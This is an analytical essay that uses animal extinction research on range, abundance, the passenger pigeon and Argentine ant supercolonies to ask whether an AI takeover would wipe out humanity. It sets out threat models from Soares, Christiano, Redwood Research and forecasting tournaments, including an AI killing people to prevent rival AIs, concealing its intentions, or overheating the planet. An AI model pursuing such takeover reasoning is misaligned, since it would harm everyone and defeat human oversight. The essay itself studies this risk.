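A wide geographic range has protected animals from extinction better than abundance has. *Long-term differences in extinction risk among the seven forms of rarity* (Harnik, Simpson and Payne, 2012) examined fossils of marine animals from the past 500 million years. Geographic range had the most effect on which groups died out, habitat breadth came second, and local abundance had little effect. Local abundance is how common an animal is where it lives, so a large total population could still help if it reflects a large range. According to *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?*,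 small ranges, large bodies and slow breeding appear as risk factors in both past and current extinctions.

### How humanity scores

| Trait | Effect on extinction risk | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A large range lowers it, very consistently | Lives permanently on every continent except Antarctica |
| Habitat breadth | A wide choice of habitats lowers it, very consistently | Lives in forests, deserts, mountains, cities and the Arctic |
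| Diet | A place high in the food chain raises it in island mammals | Eats plants and animals, and can live mostly on plants |
| Local abundance | Little effect in marine fossils | Very common in most places where people live |
| Body size | A large body often raises it, but not always | Larger than most mammals |
| Generation length | Long generations raise it in several groups of mammals | About 25 to 30 years, among the longest of any mammal |
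| Brain size | A large brain raised it in Nigerian mammals | Very large |

Humans are numerous and live worldwide, the two traits with the most consistent record of protecting species from extinction, and this supports the view that humanity would survive. A single fire, farm or dam could destroy every colony of an ant species confined to one mountain, but it could not destroy every human settlement.

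Humans have large bodies, long generations and large brains, all of which are linked to higher extinction risk, but these traits are probably less dangerous for people than for other animals. Species with long generations replace their dead slowly, yet the human population has doubled in under fifty years, largely because people learned to keep most of their children alive. The link between large brains and high risk in Nigeria may exist because hunters target large-brained animals. People can use their brains to store food, build shelters and prepare for danger.

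Humanity could also survive losing 99.9% of its members, because millions of people would remain. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill nearly all of those survivors too, or leave them unable to raise children.

### Range relative to reach

A large range protects a species because most threats cover a much smaller area. Suppose an engineer builds a reservoir that floods 100 square kilometres. An ant species that lives in only 60 of those square kilometres dies out, while one that lives across a million square kilometres, including the flooded area, loses 0.01% of its range. The engineer is equally indifferent to both species, but would need 10,000 such reservoirs to flood the second one's whole range.

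People live across most of the roughly 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. If an AI covered an area the size of India with machines and left everywhere else livable, people would lose about 2.4% of that land. Over a billion people might die or lose their homes, but humanity would be like the widespread ant species.

However, an AI can affect a much larger area than its machines occupy. A factory that covered one square kilometre but poisoned the air everywhere would affect the whole world. The machines could also spread. If they covered 100 square kilometres and that area doubled every year, they would cover all the land outside Antarctica in a little over 20 years. Humanity would then be like the ant species in the flooded valley, even though humanity's range is about two million times as large.

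Amphibians provide some evidence that a global threat can weaken the protection a species gets from living in many places. In Zhang and colleagues' data, island amphibians were at no greater risk than other amphibians. The researchers think this is partly because the main threats to amphibians, such as a deadly skin fungus, pollution and climate change, affect islands and continents alike. They also suggest other reasons, including gaps in the data and earlier extinctions of the most vulnerable species. Even among island amphibians, species with smaller ranges were at higher risk, so a large range still helped to some extent.

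Other protective traits can also stop working when a threat reaches most of a species. In *Threat intensification reshapes trait-response relationships in birds and mammals*, Bull, Blomberg and colleagues examined 9,262 cases of a species responding to hunting, habitat change, or invasive species and disease. When hunting affected less than half of a mammal species' population, fast breeders such as mice and rats coped better than slow breeders such as elephants. When it affected more than half, the researchers found no difference between them.

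Habitat change sometimes reversed the pattern. Rabbits and hares were among the best-protected mammals when habitat change affected less than half their population, but among the most vulnerable when it affected over 90%. The study didn't test range as a protective trait, but it suggests that how well a species copes with limited threats is a poor guide to how it would cope with one that affected nearly all its members.

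### Why an AI might make the whole Earth unlivable

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gives several reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) to expect worldwide destruction from an AI that is completely indifferent to people. One reason is that living things contain energy, which the AI could take in addition to the far larger supply from the Sun. It would consume the living world if doing so yielded more energy than it used.

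Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning the living matter on a square metre releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. As a commenter pointed out, plants took much longer than that to store the energy, and an AI could burn it only once. Solar panels that caught all the light would produce as much in ten days. But Soares thinks even a small early boost could be valuable, because the AI might reach more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. If the AI later surrounded the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze.

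Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first, and that killing everyone might be easier than watching people who were trying to avoid being watched. One commenter replied that the AI could destroy human technology instead, since eight billion people living like cavemen would be unlikely to build a rival soon, but admitted that most of them might die anyway without modern supply chains. Another participant thought a superintelligence could assign several AI guards to every person with far less than a trillionth of its resources.

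The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares had not said how much an AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano guesses that it would increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by about a month. If so, even a very weak preference for human survival would be enough to save people. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano notes that humanity would willingly spend far more than that to preserve nature or spare people whom most others barely care about.

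This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's point that Bernard Arnault doesn't send strangers $77. Arnault has no reason to pay any one of them, but people with only a mild interest in wildlife pay for nature reserves. The disagreement is therefore about whether a misaligned AI would care about humans even slightly. Soares thinks that giving it even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as aligning it fully. An AI that cared about something resembling humans might replace them with a version it preferred. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences would probably be messy, like human preferences, so nobody can be confident that it wouldn't care about humans at all.

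Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, most likely through a war between AIs. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to a whole civilisation but could make one side lose a war, so rival AIs might ruin the Earth in a race rather than risk slowing down. AIs too weak to win safely might also kill many people while taking over. Soares doesn't expect a long fight over resources, because one AI could quickly become much stronger than the rest.

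Soares answered the main objection by saying that the post argues only that a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and that a separate argument has to show that a real AI would be that indifferent. This is a fair defence of the post, but the forecast of extinction still depends on that separate argument, which Soares chose not to make there.

Another participant separated mass death from extinction. They first estimated that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone, which gives a 33% chance of extinction. They later lowered the 50% to about 20%, which would reduce the chance of extinction to about 13% if the two-thirds stayed the same. These estimates are guesses, but the participant considered it a serious possibility that a few people would survive even a disaster that killed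 almost everyone.

### Whether a more capable agent would want the same things

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's book, the writer who thought ants survive because their needs differ from humans' also thought that people expect a superintelligence to compete with them for resources because they imagine it as too much like themselves. The writer conceded that an early AI would want electricity from human power stations, but thought people and machines would be similar enough in power at that stage to negotiate.

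One critic noted that ants need organic matter, while people also use oil, nuclear power and sunlight. The critic couldn't see how a superintelligence could get by without using any of these resources, unless it discovered some unknown kind of physics. More powerful ways of getting energy also tend to do more damage. Drilling for oil, for example, does more damage than chopping wood.

Greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine want what people want, but a machine that wants different things can still harm them. In Hawking's example, an engineer building a hydroelectric dam has no use for the seeds and insects that ants eat, and the ants have no use for the power, yet the dam still drowns them. People would be safer if the machine wanted something it could take without changing the land, air, water or temperature they depend on. Materials from asteroids might qualify, but sunlight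 might not, since a large enough collector in space would leave the Earth in the dark.

### The living world that people and ants share

Humans have never come close to making the whole Earth unlivable for ants, partly because humans need much the same air, water and temperatures as ants do. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to limit chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, largely because more ultraviolet light would cause skin cancer and damage crops. The agreement also protected many other species, whether or not the negotiators cared about them.

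This shared dependence protects ants as a family and helps widespread species, but it offers little protection to a species with a small range, because people can clear the only forest where it lives and still have enough air and food. This fits the record in Fiji, where people and ants are both numerous but most of the endemic ant species have declined.

Machines might not have the same reason to stop. They don't breathe or eat, and oxygen and moisture corrode many of their parts. At first an AI would have a practical reason to keep people alive, because it would depend on them to run its power stations and chip factories. That reason would disappear once robots could do the work.

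A rough calculation shows how machines could make the Earth unlivable as a side effect of their energy use. Humans use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose machines built enough fusion power plants on Earth to match today's human energy use, then doubled that output every year. In a little over nine years, their waste heat would equal 10% of the sunlight absorbed, enough to warm the planet by roughly 7°C. Two years later it would equal 40%, and the warming would exceed 20°C. People couldn't survive outdoors in most of the places they now live, but electronics can work at temperatures that would kill a person or an ant.

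Nobody knows whether an AI would do this, and it could build its power plants in space instead. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than a shell around the Sun. If Christiano is also right that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by only a month, an AI with any concern for people could easily spare them, though one without such concern would have no reason to accept the delay.

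### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon of North America is the best-known test of whether enormous numbers protect a species. Hung, Shaner and colleagues, in *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon*, put its population at 3 to 5 billion in the 1800s. Some people think it made up a quarter of North America's land birds, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *From Many, to Few, to None* (2014). Witnesses described flocks a mile wide that darkened the sky.

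People noticed as early as the mid-1700s that passenger pigeon numbers were falling, according to the Natural History Museum. Settlers cleared the forests where the pigeons nested, and feral pigs ate the acorns and nuts the birds depended on. In the mid-1800s, railways and the telegraph allowed professional hunters to find the nesting colonies and send the meat to distant cities. In 1878, one colony near Petoskey, Michigan, still covered more than 215 square miles while hunters were attacking it, according to All About Birds' *View From Sapsucker Woods*. By 1900 the species had disappeared from the wild. The last bird, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

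Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, tested possible causes of the extinction with 6,000 versions of a computer model. Each version combined different assumptions about hunting, forest loss, failed nesting and the birds' biology, and Stanton ran each one 1,000 times. Only 467 versions ever produced a fall to 1,000 females, and all of them included commercial hunting. Even in those versions, fewer than 5% of the runs ended in extinction by 1900.

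The versions closest to extinction had maximum catches of more than 4 million birds a year. That is about a thousandth of 4 billion, which helps explain why these versions also had slow population growth, large natural swings in numbers and frequent nesting failures. Forest loss roughly halved the breeding habitat and greatly reduced the number of birds, but had little effect on whether the population then collapsed completely.

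The pigeon's large range didn't save it either. At the end of Stanton's simulations, the remaining habitat was still too large for the species to count as threatened under the Red List's rules for small ranges. Only the speed of its decline would have given a warning, on average 43 years before extinction. But the birds were more concentrated than the size of their range suggests. Stanton assumed that between 40% and 80% of the breeding population nested each year in one main area about 500 km across. Hunters there could disrupt much of the species' breeding without covering its whole range.

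The birds may also have depended on living in huge flocks. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, a cancer paper that uses the pigeon as an example, suggests that flocks helped the birds avoid predators and find food and nesting sites. If predators near a colony can eat a million chicks, a colony that hatches 50 million loses 2%, while one that hatches a million loses them all. Hunting could therefore have started a decline that continued after the birds became too scarce to be worth hunting.

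Stanton considers this likely but had no data with which to model it. The last captive flock is only weak evidence. According to Audubon's *Billions to none... the extinction of the Passenger Pigeon*, the zoologist Charles Whitman had about a dozen birds in 1903, but they had stopped breeding, and only five were left by 1906. They were all descended from one pair, so inbreeding could have been the cause.

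Hung and colleagues concluded from DNA and habitat models that the passenger pigeon population had risen and fallen dramatically long before its final collapse, which could also have made it more vulnerable to hunting. Discover Wildlife's *It once numbered in the millions and even blocked out the sun* gives a reason to doubt the low population estimates from DNA: a species that averaged 300,000 birds seems unlikely to have formed a colony of over 100 million after people had already cleared much of its forest.

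The passenger pigeon went from billions to none within a century, so a population of eight billion does not by itself make humanity safe. But this one case can't show how often abundant species die out this way. People remember the pigeon because its extinction was so unusual, and Stanton's model produced that outcome only under a narrow set of conditions. *The ecological significance of extremely large flocks of birds* calls it doubtful that any other species depended so heavily on its flocks. Hung is less sure that the case is unique, and said in Scientific American's *3 Billion to Zero* that something similar may explain the loss of other species whose numbers boom and crash.

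The hunters also killed pigeons on purpose, so the case is a poor model of accidental harm from an AI. It is more useful as a warning that a widespread species can still depend on something a powerful agent can reach. People depend on one another for food, fuel and medicine, but they don't need to gather in the millions to raise children.

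## Whether an interconnected humanity would fail all at once

Most people rely on food, fuel and medicine produced far away. If the systems that deliver these things failed, billions of people could die. Even if civilisation collapsed as a result, the species might survive, because people lived without electricity or world trade for nearly all of human history.

### What people would lose without trade and power

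Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's food crosses a national border. By a common estimate, about half of all people depend on crops grown with factory-made nitrogen fertiliser. If that fertiliser disappeared and nothing replaced it, about four billion people could eventually go short of food. Cities also need electricity to pump water, keep food cold and run hospitals.

*No Place to Hide?* reviews research on which parts of the world could best withstand a global catastrophe. It covers nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, cyberattacks and electromagnetic disturbances that can disable power grids, and finds no place resilient against all of them. Australia does best across the widest range, but even it would need trade and help from other countries. The traits that most often protect a place include isolation and the ability to grow its own food. These traits can conflict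 with other needs, since an island that closes its ports to keep out a disease may also run short of medicine and spare parts.

New Zealand, for example, exports far more food than its people eat, but has imported all its refined fuel since its only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022. Smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause frosts that kill many crops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that New Zealand doesn't currently grow enough frost-resistant crops to feed all its citizens in those conditions. It could make up the difference by growing more of these crops, using greenhouses, or raising livestock on hardy grasses. Even if the country could feed only one in ten of its roughly five million people, half a million could survive.

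### How small a group could recover

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Several thousand people lived there without outside trade until Europeans arrived. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who probably number no more than a few hundred, still refuse contact. A few thousand people can evidently survive alone for a very long time if they know how to live off the land and sea. Most city residents don't know how, so people who already farm, fish or herd for themselves would have the best chance in a collapse.

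The Tasmanians also show that having survived in isolation does not protect a people from a more powerful newcomer. They had managed alone for ten thousand years when British settlers who wanted their land arrived in 1803. Violence and disease killed most of the Tasmanians within about thirty years, though their descendants live on today.

Nobody knows the smallest number of people who could rebuild a population. An old rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a species needs at least 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep its genetic diversity in the long term. By the formula used earlier for Fiji's ants, a population loses about 1% of its diversity per generation with 50 breeding adults and 0.1% with 500. Some biologists now think both thresholds should be twice as high.

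Smaller groups than that have sometimes survived. In 1790 fewer than thirty people, mutineers from the *Bounty* and the Tahitians with them, settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. Ten years later violence and illness had left only one of the men alive, but by 1856 the island had nearly 200 people. But Pitcairn is famous because its settlers survived, and other small settlements have failed. The Norse colony in Greenland, with perhaps two thousand people, disappeared in the fifteenth century after more than 400 years. A bad harvest or a feud can wipe out a small group long before inbreeding becomes a problem.

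### A hundred isolated groups

Suppose a collapse leaves a hundred isolated groups of people, each with a 5% chance of surviving in the long run. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average, five groups would survive.

If there is also a 50% chance of a common shock that kills every group, the chance that anyone survives falls to about 50%, by the formula used earlier for the ant family. Having a thousand groups instead of a hundred would hardly change this, because the shock would kill them all.

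Connections between the groups can also lower the odds that any survive, even without a common shock. If the hundred groups were so interdependent that they survived or died in five blocs of twenty, each with a 5% chance of survival, the chance that at least one bloc survived would be only 23%. If they formed a single bloc, it would be 5%. But groups that trade can help each other through a bad year, so a bloc's chance might be much better than 5%. A single bloc would need a 99.4% chance of survival to match a hundred independent groups.

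Interconnection makes humanity more vulnerable only to harms that spread through the connections. A disease spreads through contact, a software failure spreads between computers that share code or data, and a collapse in trade hurts places that rely on imports. A group with no outside contact would escape all three.

Smoke from a nuclear war would reach that group anyway. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities may send smoke into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. The smoke would then spread around the globe and block sunlight for several years, even for a tribe that had never heard of the war. Cutting trade links would make matters worse for everyone else, because countries with failed harvests could no longer import food.

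A disaster can harm everyone without killing everyone. The 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world's land by about 1.9°C the following year and contributed to famines in Europe, India and China, but most people survived. The effects of a larger disaster might also vary by place. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites climate models in which a nuclear winter affects island nations in the Southern Hemisphere less than the large northern landmasses. A disaster would have to make even the best refuges unlivable to act as the common shock in the example.

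### Whether an AI could kill the last survivors

Many forecasters doubt that an AI could kill everyone. A researcher at the policy institute RAND studied how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change against humanity, and wrote in Scientific American that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. The researcher thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are so numerous and spread out.

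The same argument was common in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. They worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI at war with powerful states would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons.

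The uncontacted tribes are better evidence than the Sahara, where many people live in towns and buy imported food. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so the survival of about half of the tribespeople would alone be enough to avoid it. Under that definition, a population that many biologists would expect to recover could count as extinct.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
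|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough idea of how hard each group thought it would be to kill the last survivors. The superforecasters' figures imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' imply 25%. Apparently, both groups expected most catastrophes to leave survivors, but neither considered extinction a remote possibility once a catastrophe had begun.

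*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Their later record doesn't settle the disagreement, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The forecasts also all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a follow-up project, the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that one of the main sources of disagreement was whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

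*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from the educational site AISafety.info, replies to the tournament's argument. It accepts that remote groups might survive a nuclear or biological attack, and that an AI might leave them alone as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. But it argues that the side effects of the AI's industry would eventually reach them, even if the AI didn't know where they lived. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius and antibodies can stop a disease, but an industrial economy could keep growing until it ran out of matter and energy in the solar system. Its industry might cover or overheat the planet, or the AI might cool the planet to make computing more efficient.

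Some tournament participants also saw this danger. One team imagined an AI that reduced the oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding, without accounting for the living things that need it.

The two sides address different parts of the hundred-groups example. The forecasters explain why scattered groups are hard to kill one at a time, which supports the 99.4% figure. AISafety.info argues that a misaligned superintelligence in control of the world would be a common shock, in which case hiding would only delay extinction. The forecasters' argument works for an AI that has to hunt people down, but being scattered would offer little protection against one that transforms the planet.

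The reply depends on assumptions that the article states, and they may not hold. People could stop the AI partway, or it might care about them slightly. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, like Christiano, estimates that sparing the Earth would take a tiny share of an AI's resources, though an impatient AI might still refuse to do it. The survival of a remote village would then depend much more on the AI's preferences than on the village's distance from a city.

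### A society of ants that spans continents

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, is the closest ant equivalent to an interconnected humanity. It comes from the river basins around the Paraná in South America, and trade has carried it around the world. It now lives outdoors in 40 countries beyond its native range, according to *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile* by Angulo, Guénard and colleagues.

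Ants of many species attack workers from other nests. Argentine ants recognise outsiders by the waxy chemicals on their bodies, which depend partly on their genes. The populations outside South America descend from few founders, so their members are genetically similar and carry similar chemicals. Workers from different nests therefore accept each other, and biologists call such a group of nests a supercolony.

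Researchers find the boundaries between supercolonies by putting workers from two nests together and watching whether they fight. In South America, supercolonies stretch from 50 metres to 6 kilometres, and workers from farther apart usually fight. But workers from the largest supercolonies in Europe, California, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Hawaii did not fight one another, so by this test they belong to a single society that spans several continents.

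A supercolony also has no single queen whose death could end it. Each nest has many queens, and workers kill up to 90% of them every spring. New queens mate inside the nest and start laying eggs within days.

Ants in a supercolony tolerate each other, but distant nests, such as those in Japan and California, don't depend on each other. Countries, by contrast, may be hostile and still need each other's grain and fuel. A supercolony is therefore a poor model of a trade collapse, though it can show how harm spreads among individuals in close contact.

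In one field experiment that Angulo and colleagues describe, researchers sprayed some Argentine ants with the insecticide fipronil and released them. The ants passed the poison to others, and the population fell by more than 90% within 24 hours.

Killing the last few ants is much harder. On Tiritiri Matangi, an island in New Zealand, pest controllers took 16 years to eradicate Argentine ants from two areas totalling 11 hectares, using bait with the same insecticide. Sprays have a better record. Most of the roughly 3,000 local populations that people have eradicated were in Western Australia, in a programme that mainly sprayed insecticide. Each ant has to find bait herself or get it from other ants, but a spray can treat the whole area whether or not the ants share food. The programmes differed in other ways too, so this isn't a fair test of the two methods, but it fits the hundred-groups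 example, where harm that depends on contact tends to leave survivors.

### The ants that disappeared from New Zealand

Argentine ants reached New Zealand by 1990, probably from a single nest that came by way of Australia. They formed one supercolony, and in 2011 researchers at Victoria University of Wellington reported that many of its local populations had collapsed without human intervention. According to *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, which summarises their work, the researchers revisited 150 places with earlier records of the ants and found them gone from 40%. Many other populations had shrunk from several hectares to one or two nests. *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants* puts the average survival time of a population at 14.1 years.

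*Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011) reports that Phil Lester, one of the researchers, suspected that disease killed the colonies. Ants from a single nest would have little genetic diversity, so an infection that could kill one might kill most of them. The colonies' steady supply of new queens would help little if they were vulnerable to the same disease.

Other scientists doubted that so many populations had died out. In Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011), Darren Ward argued that some ants had probably moved and that householders or pest controllers had poisoned others. Ward said that surveyors had only a 50 to 60% chance of finding Argentine ants with current methods. If that applied to this survey and every population was still there, the surveyors would have missed 40 to 50% of them, enough to explain all the apparent losses. But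 large infestations are presumably easier to find, and missed ants don't explain why many of the populations they found had shrunk so much.

Nobody has shown that disease caused the declines. *Single-stranded RNA viruses infecting the invasive Argentine ant, Linepithema humile* (Gruber, Cooling and colleagues, 2017) reports several viruses in New Zealand's Argentine ants, including two that cause disease in honey bees. At least three were multiplying inside the ants. Workers often move between nests, which could help a virus spread, but the researchers could not say whether the viruses had reduced the ants' numbers. *Different bacterial and viral pathogens trigger distinct immune responses* warns that biologists often blame disease for the collapse of an invasive species without direct evidence. The ants may also have declined because they had eaten most of their prey. They eat less animal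 food as an invasion goes on, which suggests that it is running out.

Better evidence comes from another invasive species, the garden ant *Lasius neglectus*. *The Association between Virus Prevalence and Intercolonial Aggression Levels* describes research in which frequent contact between colonies made a supercolony more vulnerable to fungal infection. Biologists call this the vulnerable supercolony hypothesis. It is plausible for the Argentine ant, but the New Zealand survey didn't test it.

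Even if disease was responsible, the supercolony's local populations disappeared at different times, usually after 10 to 18 years. The Department of Conservation's *Argentine ant* page lists the species in many parts of New Zealand, from Northland to Christchurch, and the same society survives on other continents. A human disease might also spread unevenly, and people are far more genetically varied than ants from a single nest, so some would be more likely to resist it. The New Zealand ants are therefore weak evidence that a connected society tends to collapse all at once.

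### How connection helps people

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides the path to extinction into three stages: a disaster begins, grows to a global scale and reaches everyone. People can prevent it from beginning, respond before it becomes global, or survive it if it does. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that a disaster passes each stage.

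Closer connections between people can make humanity safer even if they help disasters spread. Suppose a type of disaster has a 10% chance of beginning, a 20% chance of then becoming global, and a 5% chance of then killing everyone. The overall risk of extinction is 0.1%. If closer connections doubled the chance of global spread, the risk would rise to 0.2%. But if they also let people prevent three-quarters of such disasters from beginning, it would fall to 0.05%.

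During the COVID-19 pandemic, global connections both spread the disease and sped up the response. Air travel carried the virus around the world within weeks. But Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence in January 2020, researchers abroad used the sequence to design vaccines within days, and countries began mass vaccination that December. Ants in a supercolony can also spread disease to one another, but they can't send information about it to another continent before the disease arrives.

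*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, concludes that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes would be better prepared for those that threaten extinction. It would have more resources, better ways to spot new threats and more practice at working together. Isolated villages might be safer from a pandemic, but they couldn't build a vaccine factory or deflect an asteroid.

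These advantages may be less useful against a superintelligence, which might hide its intentions until resistance was hopeless and could attack the networks people would use to warn each other. Countries and companies may also fail to cooperate, since each could fear that its rivals would carry on if it stopped. Some tournament participants, however, expected the world's armed forces to fight back while an AI was still trying to take over mines, chip factories and robot production.

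People have their best chance of stopping a superintelligence before it exists. Developers need advanced chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity, which come from an economy that people run. If governments agreed to, they could restrict these supplies to slow or stop a dangerous project. A superintelligence can't exist unless people build it or build the machines that do, whereas the ants in Hawking's example had no part in building the dam and no way to object to it.
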